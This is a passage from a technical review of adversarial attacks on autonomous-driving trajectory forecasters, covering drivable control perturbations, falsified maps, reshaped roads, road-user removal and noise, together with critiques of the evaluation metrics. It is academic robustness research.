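The absolute size of the errors is also hard to interpret, because the attack may alter each of the models' 97 inputs by up to 0.05 in whatever unit that input uses. These inputs describe the ego vehicle, its lane and up to ten nearby objects. A change of 0.05 alters the distance to another car by only 5 cm, but if lane curvature is in the usual unit of radians per metre, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed such a bend at 10 m/s would be almost 10 m away from the straight path after two seconds. A model that relied on the false curvature could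 therefore produce the whole reported error without any hidden flaw. The attack may also change the entries that record whether an object is present, which are normally 0 or 1, to values that no working system would send. The team list attacks on individual inputs as future work, and these would show which inputs cause the errors.

### What fixed recordings can establish

All of these experiments are open-loop, meaning the forecasts never influence what happens next. That makes them easy to run and repeat, and allows fair comparisons. A researcher can test two forecasters on the same 100 scenes under the same limits, or remove the map or the surrounding traffic and see what changes. The finding that the altered car's own history dominates the forecast came from this sort of test and would have been hard to get any other way. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists within the stated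 limits, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one.

An attack's success rate does not measure how often prediction errors occur in traffic, because the attack searches for the worst history near a recorded one. Zhang and colleagues observe that a small fraction of normal trajectories have the same unsteady speed as their adversarial ones and cannot be told apart from them, so similar inputs must occur on roads without any attacker. Finding out how often they occur, and whether they cause comparable errors, would require large amounts of unaltered driving data.

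Open-loop errors are also an unreliable measure of danger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the adversarial vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane, but the attack makes the forecaster predict that it will go straight. The average deviation rises only from 0.61 to 1.22 m, well below the 1.85 m at which they consider errors to begin to matter. Yet by their count the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late, and at 10 m/s it travels 25 m in that time. Whether it could still stop depends on the gap, how the planner treats a car that is already drifting across the line, and what the other driver does when the ego vehicle brakes. A recording doesn't show how the planner or the other driver would react.

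## Attacks limited to motion a real car could drive

Simple arithmetic shows when a shifted position stops being something a car could have done. The acceleration at a recorded position $p^t$ follows from that position and its two neighbours:

$$a^t=\frac{p^{t+1}-2p^t+p^{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Moving only $p^t$ by a distance $d$ therefore changes the acceleration there by $2d/\Delta t^2$. At the two positions per second of nuScenes and ApolloScape, a 1 m shift changes the acceleration by 8 m/s², close to the hardest braking a car can manage. At L-GAP's ten positions per second, a 0.9 m shift changes it by 180 m/s², about 18 times the acceleration of gravity. These changes double if the attack also moves the two neighbouring positions the same distance in the opposite direction.

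A slow drift is much easier for a real car than a sudden jump. A car that accelerates by an extra 1.5 m/s² for 1.1 s, the length of an L-GAP history, ends up 0.9 m ahead of where it would have been. A bound of 0.9 m is therefore compatible with real driving, even at ten positions per second, as long as the car doesn't jump back and forth within it. An attack can rule out such jumps by altering the car's acceleration and steering and computing its positions from them.

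### From positions to controls and back

This method, control perturbation, describes a car's motion by its acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of its path. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so 0.2 per metre is a circle with a radius of 5 m. A simple vehicle model turns these controls into positions. In the version that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use, the car has a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$, and each step first updates these two,

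$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\Delta t\,\kappa^t v^t,\qquad v^{t+1}=v^t+\Delta t\,a^t,$$

and then moves the car in the new direction at the new speed:

$$p^{t+1}=p^t+\Delta t\,v^{t+1}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta^{t+1}\\ \sin\theta^{t+1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same equations, solved for the controls, recover them from a recording:

$$a^t=\frac{v^{t+1}-v^t}{\Delta t},\qquad \kappa^t=\frac{\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t}{v^t\,\Delta t}.$$

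The attack recovers the car's controls at every step, adds small changes within set limits, and runs the model forwards from the car's first recorded position to get a new history. It then gives that history to the forecaster and updates the changes using the gradient of the objective with respect to them.

The effects of changes to the controls accumulate. If a car is driving at 5 m/s and the attack adds a curvature of 0.05 per metre for one second, the car turns by 14 degrees and moves about 0.6 m sideways. Every later position shifts too, which is why the altered histories are smooth.

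Many recordings contain only positions, so the starting speed and heading have to be calculated from the first two. A car that starts to reverse would otherwise appear to have spun round on the spot, with an impossibly high curvature, so Schumann and colleagues treat reversing as a change in the sign of the car's speed.

They let the attack change acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, and cap the resulting curvature at 0.2 per metre. That cap suits low speeds, but at 10 m/s it allows a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can hold. Zhang and colleagues instead limit sideways acceleration but not curvature. Their ApolloScape limit of 1.9 m/s² would let a car moving at 1 m/s turn in a circle with a radius of half a metre. A strict test would limit both curvature and sideways acceleration.

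### Scoring an altered past against the recorded future

Control perturbation makes the altered history drivable, but the score is still unfair because ADE compares the forecast with the recorded future, as it does with shifted positions. A car that had driven the altered history might have done something else next.

Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s in an L-GAP recording, but in the altered history it brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², for 1.1 s. When the forecast is made, the car is 0.9 m behind its recorded position and travelling at 8.35 m/s. The forecaster reasonably predicts that the car will keep that speed. If it does, the forecast is exactly right, yet the forecast's ADE measured against the recording is about 2.0 m. To catch up with its recorded position within 1.2 s, the car would have to accelerate at 4 m/s², which is close to full throttle for an ordinary car.

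Sometimes an attack alters a car's history so much that the car can no longer follow its recorded future. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a car about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. The altered history may put the car at a position and speed from which it can't make the turn. If the model then predicts that the car won't turn left, the ADE is large even though the prediction is correct and the attack has failed.

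When the attacker falsifies data, the recorded future is the right comparison because the real car never leaves its recorded path. When the attacker drives the altered path, the right comparison depends on whether the driver is meant to be hostile or ordinary. A hostile driver can choose any future within the car's reach, so the recorded future only needs to be one the car can still reach. An ordinary driver who happened to brake would probably keep braking or hold the lower speed, so a test of ordinary traffic needs a recorded future that is still likely. The attacks below address reachability to varying degrees. None of them tests whether the recorded future is still likely, which would require data on what people do after driving in the altered way.

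### Drivable attacks on nuScenes

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of attacking trajectory prediction models through a car's controls. They attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a transformer in which one road user's state at one moment can directly affect another's state at a different moment. They tested each model with and without a map on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes.

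The attack uses four past positions per car, half a second apart, which is too few to estimate acceleration and curvature well, so Cao and colleagues first fill in a dense path between them. They start with straight lines and adjust the controls until the path passes through the recorded positions and stays within the limits of a real vehicle. The attack then alters the controls over 30 steps of projected gradient descent. Its objective combines the forecast error with penalties for approaching other road users, for exceeding vehicle limits, and for straying from the original path, with a tolerance of 1 m. Jeroen Hagenus (2024) points out in the master's thesis that led to Schumann and colleagues' 2025 paper that this last penalty grows with distance but has no absolute limit, so some altered paths may stray considerably.

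Cao and colleagues tried two versions of their attack. One fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets everything after it change, while the other fixes the state at the moment of the forecast. They compared both with the position attack of Zhang and colleagues, first as published and then with limits, including one on curvature, that keep it to motion a real vehicle could make. The figures are ADE in metres.

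| Forecaster | No attack | Controls, start fixed | Controls, final state fixed | Zhang and colleagues' attack | The same with vehicle limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 3.39 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| AgentFormer | 2.20 | 3.81 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 2.20 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.53 | 1.93 |
| Trajectron++ | 2.10 | 3.58 | 2.49 | 2.76 | 2.17 |

ADE rose by 70 to 85% with the start fixed, but by only 15 to 32% with the final state fixed. Cao and colleagues conclude that forecasters rely heavily on a car's current state, which is surely true. But fixing that state also makes the score fairer. The car ends its altered history with the same position, speed and heading as in the recording, so it could go on to drive the recorded future, and errors measured against that future are real errors.

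The fairer version of the attack added 21 to 45% as much error as the freer version. The rest of the freer version's added error came from both stronger deception and cars that were no longer heading for their recorded positions, and the experiment can't separate the two. The fairer version still raised the miss rate of Trajectron++ with a map from 35.1% to 47.5%.

Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly that road user's forecast affects the ego vehicle's planning cost. The version with the start fixed raised the weighted ADE by 40 to 53%, compared with 70 to 85% for plain ADE. The planner was apparently less sensitive to many of the forecasts that the attack damaged most. The attack damaged forecasts for the adversarial vehicle itself much more than those for other road users.

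The perturbations still caused at least 77% of the original increase in error when transferred between versions of the same network with and without a map. Cao and colleagues showed 50 altered trajectories to five people with driving licences, who judged that, on average, 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. This is some evidence that the paths look like legal driving, but the participants only saw them drawn on a map.

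### Steering back to the recorded path

*SA-Attack* (2024) criticises the method of Cao and colleagues because the altered path can drift away from the original and leave an unnatural join where the recorded future begins. Its own attack first searches for damaging positions with little regard for whether a car could reach them, using 20 random starting points and a bound of 1 m. A simulated car then follows these positions. At each step it picks a target point ahead, at a distance proportional to its speed, calculates the curvature needed to reach that point, adjusts its steering towards that curvature no faster than a steering system would allow, and moves 20 cm. Its last target is the first position of the recorded future, so that the car returns to the recording.

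Across the five pairs of model and dataset that DTP-Attack later used, total ADE rose by 120% and total FDE by 82%. For Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, ADE rose from 1.99 to 5.34 m. The altered cars never accelerated or braked harder than 1.8 m/s², so their motion was both physically possible and gentle.

These errors are large for such mild driving, and the reconstruction may cause part of them. The simulated car travels at the average speed of the scene, and the attack samples the finished path at equal intervals, which seems to even out any braking or acceleration in the original. If a driver was slowing for a red light, the altered history would show a car at constant speed, and the forecaster would reasonably predict that it would keep going. Because the car stops in the recorded future, that prediction would be scored as an error. Running unaltered histories through the same reconstruction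 would show how much of the error comes from this.

### An experiment with left turns

Schumann and colleagues let the attack alter the adversarial vehicle's future as well as its past. They do this to restrict the search to histories from which the car can still drive a path close to the recorded one. The altered future does not directly affect the forecast, which depends only on the past.

They attacked Trajectron++ on the 1,024 simulator left turns from L-GAP, with a bound of 0.9 m. To enforce it, they add a penalty to the objective,

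$$-\ln(d_{\max}-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the recording and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 m. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9 m, and if an update would cross the boundary, the algorithm halves the step until it doesn't. For the past, $d$ is usually the distance to the car's recorded position at the same moment. For the future, it is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may arrive early or late but has to make the same turn.

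The table compares four attacks that maximise ADE. The last three columns give averages over all the turns.

| Attack | ADE | Largest shift in the past | Acceleration | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | – | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Shifted positions | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53.4 m/s² | 20.9 per metre |
| Shifted positions, Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49.4 m/s² | 20.1 per metre |
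| Control perturbation | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Control perturbation, future also constrained | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.005 per metre |

An average acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times gravity, and a curvature of 21 per metre is a turn with a radius of under 5 cm. The forecaster's training data contained nothing like these inputs, and no road user will produce them. Restricting the attack to drivable controls removed 77% of the error that the position attack had added. Constraining the future motion as well raised the reduction to 97%.

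The 1.030 m produced by control perturbation alone is also largely due to how the error is scored. The largest shift in the car's past positions averaged 0.84 m. Because changes to the controls accumulate, this shift probably comes at or near the end of the history. If so, a forecaster that predicted the recorded manoeuvre perfectly, but from the car's new position, would still have an ADE of around 0.84 m. The curvature figures suggest the attack worked mainly by changing the car's speed, as in the braking example above.

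The 3% figure understates how much of the measured weakness was real, because the attack that maximised ADE fell well short of the worst case. Under the same constraints, an attack that maximised FDE produced an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice that of the ADE attack. The ADE attack's perturbations used an average of only 0.15 m of the permitted 0.9 m. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the FDE attack gets a stronger gradient because it depends only on the last step, where the errors are usually largest. Based on the FDE attack's result, drivable motion with a constrained future accounts for at least 12% of the added error.

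An error of 0.58 m is still modest, but these forecasts cover only 1.2 s, and the position error from a small difference in speed grows with time. On NGSIM, Zhang and colleagues' limits of 1.5 m/s² and 1 m in either direction let an attack change a car's speed by roughly 2.4 m/s. A model that assumed the car would hold this altered speed over the five-second horizon would miss the recorded positions by more than 7 m on average. The L-GAP results are therefore a poor guide to the errors that drivable motion can cause in longer forecasts, whether those errors come from a model's weakness or from the mismatch between the altered motion and the recorded future.

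The collision figures also suggest that large errors are not necessarily dangerous. Without an attack, 1.5% of the forecast paths ran into the ego vehicle. The position attack with an ADE of 4.045 m reduced this to 0.7%. Attacks designed to fake a collision raised it to only about 2%, whether they shifted positions or altered controls. To make the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, an attacker would need forecasts that cross its path, and at this intersection even trajectories that no real car could drive rarely produced them.

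### The dispute over realistic limits

Zhang and colleagues' method takes its limits on motion from statistics of the recordings, and other papers object that these limits allow impossible motion. Cao and colleagues found accelerations above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Between 9 and 14% of the trajectories that the method produced on that dataset turned more sharply than a car can. *SA-Attack* found that about 10% of the method's trajectories exceeded an acceleration of 6 m/s², which it takes as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. Schumann and colleagues found that the statistical limits reduced the average acceleration on L-GAP only from 53 to 49 m/s², and they conclude that such attacks are not a valid way to assess robustness.

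The L-GAP result is less damaging than it looks because, as Schumann and colleagues point out, the simulator recordings include several collisions. A car that hits something at 10 m/s and stops within a tenth of a second decelerates at 100 m/s², and a few such events can widen the limits until they exclude very little. They accept that this restricts their conclusions and suggest setting the limits from a quantile of the data, which a few extreme values would hardly affect. Their own method also takes its absolute acceleration limits from these recordings, but it avoids the problem because a second limit keeps each acceleration within 2 m/s² of its recorded value.

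Sampling rates explain much of the remaining disagreement. At two positions per second, a shift of 1 m implies accelerations near the limit of what a car can do, and roughly nine in ten of the altered trajectories passed each of the two tests on nuScenes. The tests checked different quantities, so the share that passed both may be lower. At ten positions per second, nearly any irregular shift is impossible. The criticism is therefore decisive for L-GAP but fairly mild for the datasets on which Zhang and colleagues reported most of their results.

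Cao and colleagues' comparison seems to contradict this, because their vehicle limits cut the increase in ADE from the position attack to 3% or less. If most of the attack's trajectories were already drivable, stricter limits should have weakened it less. The likely cause is the attack's rescaling, in which a single violation shrinks the whole perturbation. If the recorded history is already at a limit, the rescaling may allow no perturbation at all. Control perturbation raised ADE by at least 15% under comparable limits, even with the final state fixed. The position attack's small effect is therefore better evidence of a weak search than of forecasters that are robust to drivable motion.

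Li and colleagues object to all explicit limits because they argue that hand-set constraints cannot capture the complexity of real vehicle dynamics. The vehicle model is crude. It has no tyres and no delay between steering and turning, and it lets the curvature jump from one extreme to the other between two steps. In a typical car, changing the curvature from 0.05 per metre to the left to 0.05 per metre to the right would require turning the steering wheel more than 200 degrees, and at ten steps per second the driver would have a tenth of a second to do it. But these faults are small compared with an average acceleration of 53 m/s², and Li and colleagues also use a vehicle model in their success check. A limit on how fast the steering may change, as in *SA-Attack*, would remove the worst of these faults.

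A more basic gap is that these experiments only calculate whether a car could drive the altered trajectories. If a professional driver or a steering robot followed a sample of them on a test track, researchers could measure how precisely a car can reproduce them and whether the forecast still changes despite any deviations.

### The same attack at roundabouts

Drivable attacks seem fairly weak on the left turns, but stronger in a later test. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues repeated the attack with its constrained future on two models and two datasets, as a baseline for testing a defence. These are the ADEs in metres with no defence in place.

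| Forecaster | Dataset | No attack | 0.25 m bound | 0.5 m bound | 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT | L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++ | rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT | rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

With a bound of 0.25 m, the attack multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43 at the German roundabouts. With the same bound, it raised the error of Trajectron++ on the left turns by 40% and that of ADAPT at the roundabouts by 22%. Drivable motion can therefore cause very large errors, at least in one combination of model and traffic. Without an attack, Trajectron++ was the more accurate model on both datasets, so anyone choosing a model for the roundabouts by its ordinary accuracy would have picked the one whose error the attack increased more.

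The errors of Trajectron++ at the roundabouts grow little as the bound increases. AutoBot and Wayformer showed a similar pattern in *STEP*, where the processing of the trajectories may have caused the errors, rather than the adversarial change. That explanation is less likely here. In their defence experiments, Schumann and colleagues took unattacked roundabout histories, added random noise to the controls and rebuilt the positions with the vehicle model. When Trajectron++ averaged its predictions over 20 such copies, its ADE was 0.533 m at the lowest noise level. If the rebuilding itself had caused the error, averaging would not have removed it. Trajectron++ does seem to depend on fine details of the recorded motion, since random noise alone made its forecasts more than four times worse. However, an optimised perturbation with a bound of 0.25 m added nearly twelve times as much error as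 the noise.

It is unclear why the results on the two datasets differ so much. The datasets cover different types of junction, one comes from real traffic and the other from a simulator, and the L-GAP models were also trained on nuScenes. An experiment that varied these factors one at a time would be more useful than another average across models. Schumann and colleagues note that such attacks transfer remarkably well between models trained on similar data.

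### Collisions that the forecast doesn't show

The concealed-collision attack that Schumann and colleagues introduced in 2025 minimises

$$\min_t\lVert\tilde y^t-y_{\text{ego}}^t\rVert+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\tilde m^t-m^t\rVert ,$$

where $\tilde y$ is the adversarial vehicle's altered future and $y_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego vehicle's recorded one. The averages of the 100 forecast paths from the altered and the original past are $\tilde m$ and $m$. The first term pulls the two cars together, and the second penalises any change in the forecast.

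The attack worked in more than 70% of the left turns with every method. With control perturbation, 72% of the altered futures ran into the ego vehicle. The forecasts looked almost the same as without an attack. Collisions occurred in 1.8% of the predicted paths, compared with 1.5% without an attack. ADE was 0.105 or 0.123 m, depending on how the attack constrained the past, compared with 0.115 m without an attack. The forecasts cover only 1.2 s, so the crash would happen within that time.

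It is doubtful whether this exposes a flaw in the forecaster. The largest gap between the altered and recorded pasts averaged only 5 to 7 cm, so a good forecaster should make nearly identical predictions from them. The driver's behaviour changed after the forecast, and in these runs only the limits on the controls restricted that behaviour. In 1.2 s, an extra acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a car 1.4 m further along its path, and at 5 m/s an extra curvature of 0.05 per metre moves it 0.9 m sideways. When a car turns closely in front of or behind an oncoming one, changes of that size can turn a near miss into a crash with no earlier sign to warn the forecaster or a human driver in the oncoming car.

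Counting the collisions when only the future is altered and the past is left as recorded would largely settle the matter. If the rate is still around 70%, perturbing the past contributes nothing, and the attack shows only that a driver can swerve into someone at the last moment. The real collisions in L-GAP offer another test. If the drivers moved differently before those crashes than before safe turns, and Trajectron++ missed the difference, the model would have a real weakness that developers could try to fix.

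The danger to the ego vehicle is the same whether the forecaster is flawed or the future is uncertain, but the remedy is different. Better forecasting can't reveal a decision the other driver hasn't made yet. A planner could instead allow for everything the other car could physically do in the next second or so. That would avoid many of these crashes, but the ego vehicle would have to slow down for almost every oncoming car that might turn.

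## Changes to the map, the road and the other road users

The attacks described so far change the recent motion of one vehicle. Researchers have also tested prediction models by changing the map, the road or the other road users. How to interpret a large error depends on whether the researchers searched for the most damaging change or made the same edit to every scene, and on whether the correct forecast should have stayed the same.

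### Falsified maps

Trajectory prediction models take maps as either images or rows of points. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use images. For each road user, they cut out a local map of 100 by 100 pixels, with a separate layer of 0s and 1s for each kind of feature, and rotate it to match the road user's heading. A convolutional network condenses this image into a short list of numbers, which the model combines with the road user's history. LaPred and PGP represent each lane as a row of points. PGP's input also includes the direction of each stretch of lane and whether it lies on a stop line or a crossing.

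Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, attacked all four models on nuScenes. They assume the attacker can alter maps on the server the car downloads them from, and has white-box or black-box access to the forecaster. The white-box attack searches for the change that most increases ADE and FDE together. It may change any pixel by up to 0.03, flip 50 pixels, or move each lane point by up to 1 m along each axis. The black-box attack uses a particle swarm to place two small patches on the image or to move the lane points. The table gives the ADE, in metres, of the best of ten forecast paths.

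| Forecaster | No attack | Faint pixel changes | 50 pixels flipped | Lane points moved | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | – | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | – | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | – | – | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | – | – | 1.73 | 1.41 |

Zheng and colleagues summarise the effect as a 29 to 110% increase in error. The lower figure is for LaPred's ADE and the upper figure is for PGP's FDE. Both are averages of the white-box and black-box results.

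The real road stays as it was, so the correct forecast doesn't change. But these are extreme worst cases, because the attack computes a separate false map for every road user at every moment, using that road user's history and actual future. A map on a server is the same for everyone, and the attacker has to alter it before the traffic arrives. To measure the threat that Zheng and colleagues describe, someone would have to alter one map of a junction and test it on all the cars that later cross it.

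A binary map, which holds only zeros and ones, also can't store the faint pixel changes, so those results describe an attacker who can alter numbers inside the car. It could, however, store the 50 flipped pixels, which raised ADE by 46% for Trajectron++ and 59% for AgentFormer.

Some of the error from moved lane points comes from following the map. An attack that moves a lane by 1 m along both axes shifts it by 1.4 m in total, so a forecaster that follows the lane should be wrong by about that much. The ADE of PGP and LaPred rose by only 0.67 and 0.51 m, but their FDE rose by 2.0 and 1.7 m, so the false lanes must sometimes have changed the predicted direction or route. Irregular spacing between points probably contributes too. LaPred passes its lane points through a layer that blends each point with its neighbours. When Zheng and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the model, the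 increase in ADE on a ten-scene subset went from 55% to 108%.

Map input helped Trajectron++ against altered trajectories, yet here the map is what misleads it. Both can be true because the map and the vehicle's history are separate sources of evidence. Suppose a forecaster estimates a car's sideways position by averaging an estimate $h$ from its history and an estimate $m$ from the map:

$$\hat y=(1-w)\,h+w\,m .$$

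If an altered history shifts $h$ by 3 m, a forecaster that gives the map no weight ($w=0$) is wrong by 3 m, and one that weights the history and the map equally is wrong by 1.5 m. If a false map shifts $m$ by 1 m, the first forecaster is unaffected and the second is wrong by 0.5 m. Real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, but an accurate input can still reduce the error caused by a false one.

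Zheng and colleagues didn't test their models without a map. If a model without a map has a larger error in ordinary traffic than the same model with a falsified map, the map is worth having even when an attacker has altered it.

### Roads with new bends

A falsified map shows a road that isn't there. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, reshape the whole scene instead, so the map is accurate and the correct forecast changes with the road. They move each point of the scene sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is:

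$$\tilde s=\big(s_x,\; s_y+f(s_x-b)\big).$$

Here $s_x$ is the distance ahead of the car, $s_y$ is the sideways position, and $b$ is 5 m. The function $f$ is zero up to that distance, and beyond it produces a single turn, a double turn or a rippling road. For each scene in the Argoverse dataset, Bahari and colleagues ran a coarse search for the worst case, trying a limited set of bends and keeping the one that put the largest share of the forecast off the road.

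They measure failure by the off-road rate, which avoids the problem with recorded futures, because almost no driver means to leave the road.

On the original scenes, 1 or 2% of forecasts failed. On the reshaped scenes, the failure rate was 66% for LaneGCN, 63% for WIMP and 82% for DATF. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane had no failures, so the roads were passable. In the scenes where LaneGCN failed, about a third of its forecast points were off the road. Its failure rate rose with the sharpness of the bends, from 8% at the gentlest setting to 35% at the next and 66% at the sharpest.

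The bends can also start very suddenly. In one example setting, the road begins to curve 5 m ahead of the car and turns by 31 degrees over the next 10 m, with a radius of about 13 m at its tightest. Bahari and colleagues slow the car down if it would exceed the speed at which its tyres lose grip, about 9 m/s here. A car could therefore be travelling at that speed half a second before the bend and not yet be braking. A skilled driver might get round, but ordinary drivers slow down earlier, so a forecaster trained on their behaviour has few examples of cars that brake this late.

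Bahari and colleagues checked that such roads exist by searching maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar shapes, and found places where LaneGCN failed. They show examples but give no failure rate for these places, so it is unclear how often a car in a new city would have this problem.

Later forecasters have the same weakness. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), 66% of the paths predicted by the forecaster HPTR left the road on reshaped Argoverse 2 scenes, compared with 1.0% for a model that uses road boundaries to guide its forecasts. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averages results across different types and strengths of bend rather than using only the worst. Wayformer's off-road score still rose about threefold on nuScenes and sixfold on Argoverse 2, so the effect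 does not depend on picking the most damaging road.

### Removing road users who don't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a fixed edit that should not change the forecast. Five people labelled each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, marking every road user who might have influenced the self-driving car that recorded it. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one person, on average 13% of those in a scene, and deleted the rest. The models then forecast the path of the recording car. The figures are the ADE, in metres, of the best of six paths.

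| Forecaster | Original | After removal | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

The paper's main result, the relative change of 25 to 38% in the last column, counts improvements as well as losses, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost. If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 m in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m in another, the average error stays at 0.4 m, but the average change is 0.2 m, or 50%. The average error of these three models rose by only 3 to 6%, and MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes. The error hardly changed in most scenes. The real concern is the few where it changed by more than 1 m, and sometimes by as much as 8 m.

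Part of the effect comes from the scenes becoming nearly empty. When Roelofs and colleagues removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across their models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 m. Removing the relevant ones caused an average change of 0.145 m, so the models do respond more to relevant road users.

Some of the changes in the forecasts may be reasonable. The recording car's path is fixed because it has already been driven, but the best forecast of that path might still change. A car two lanes away that slows for roadworks doesn't influence the driver, but it is good evidence that the driver will slow down too. The labellers also didn't have to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they only needed to mark the one directly ahead.

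*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test with two newer models, MTR and EDA. Removing the irrelevant road users changed the error per scene by 13% and 17%, while removing the relevant ones changed it by 62% and 73%. The newer models seem much better than the 2022 models at telling the two groups apart, but the comparison is rough because Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA on only a fifth of the data.

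Jost and colleagues also measured how much each neighbour improves or worsens a forecast, by adding that neighbour to different subsets of the others and averaging the effect. On nuScenes, a model called QEANet had an ADE of 1.05 m with all neighbours, 1.12 m with none and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones. They conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse. But they used the actual future to identify the helpful neighbours. Keeping only those neighbours would reduce the error even if every neighbour changed the forecast at random, because some of the random changes would be improvements.

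Their comparison of training runs is stronger evidence. When five copies of QEANet were trained on the same data from different random starts, the neighbours identified as helpful matched across copies about as often as expected by chance. The Waymo results are more encouraging. Keeping only the helpful neighbours barely changed MTR's ADE, from 0.700 to 0.695 m, while removing all of them raised it to 0.893 m.

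### Pedestrians forecast to collide

The pedestrian attack by Saadatnejad and colleagues shifts each past position of one person by up to 0.2 m and searches for shifts that bring the forecast for that person within 0.2 m of the forecast for someone else. The search also determines which neighbour the person collides with in the forecast, and when. It starts by giving every neighbour and every future moment equal weight, then adjusts the weights together with the shifts until it settles on a neighbour and a moment for which a collision is easy to produce.

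The attack raised the share of forecasts containing a collision from 7–16% to 59–90% across six models, with average shifts of only 3 to 11 cm. Such small shifts hardly affect where a person will walk, so the correct forecast should barely have changed. Random noise was much less effective than the shifts found by the attack's search. For a model called D-Pool, noise averaging 20 cm raised the collision rate from 7.3% to 17.6%, while the attack raised it to 88.0% with shifts averaging 4 cm. The attack doesn't depend on jagged paths either, since the rate was still 72% when Saadatnejad and colleagues forced the altered path to be smooth.

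A model that has learned about avoidance can still forecast a collision. If two people approach each other head-on and each is equally likely to step left or right, the single path with the smallest expected squared error for each person goes straight ahead, so the two forecasts collide. In one example, the attack failed when its search treated the neighbours' forecasts as fixed, because the model changed those forecasts to avoid the collision. The models had learned some avoidance, but a thorough search could still find attacks that worked.

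### Noise that nobody chose

Ordinary tracking errors affect every car, but the makers of most datasets clean them out of the recordings. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) put noise back into Argoverse 2 and tested five transformer forecasters. Their sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm per metre of distance, or 3 cm for a car 30 m away. For road users that the car's sensors can't detect, they assume that other vehicles report the positions by radio, and they add a larger error to account for the sender's uncertainty about its own location. The results below are for DeMo++, one of the most accurate of the five.

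| Noise | ADE of most probable path | ADE of best of six paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 m | 0.61 m |
| Sensor noise only | 1.77 m | 0.86 m |
| With 0.5 m radio error | 2.64 m | 1.33 m |
| With 1 m radio error | 3.54 m | 1.82 m |
| With 2 m radio error | 4.79 m | 2.46 m |

Salehi and colleagues call the models relatively robust to sensor noise, but the noise raised the ADE of the best path by 41%, a large increase for errors of a few centimetres. The radio results may overstate the danger because their noise appears to be independent at each time step, which at ten positions per second produces tracks that no car could drive. Real satellite positioning errors tend to drift slowly, which would shift a car's whole track but preserve its shape.

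Testing with random noise also underestimates the error that a search can cause. Suppose a forecast depends equally on $n$ recorded coordinates, and each may be wrong by $b$. An attacker can make all the errors push the forecast the same way, with a combined effect proportional to $nb$. Random errors mostly cancel, so their typical effect is proportional to $\sqrt n\,b$. With nine past positions of two coordinates each, the attacker's effect is about four times as large as that of random noise, and with fifty positions it is ten times as large.

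Real tracking errors probably fall somewhere between Gaussian noise and worst-case errors. If a tracker lags behind a moving car, for example, its errors all point the same way and don't cancel. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) pairs real tracks from a first-person camera, which contain gaps, drift and mistaken identities, with clean overhead recordings of where people went next. It is designed for robots that move among pedestrians. An equivalent for cars would be a better guide to everyday reliability than either Gaussian noise or a worst-case search.

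The choice of test can also affect which model performs best. The most accurate model in ordinary traffic was sometimes among the worst under position attacks, but models that ranked higher on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard generally had smaller errors under the noise used by Salehi and colleagues.

### Which cues the forecasts depend on

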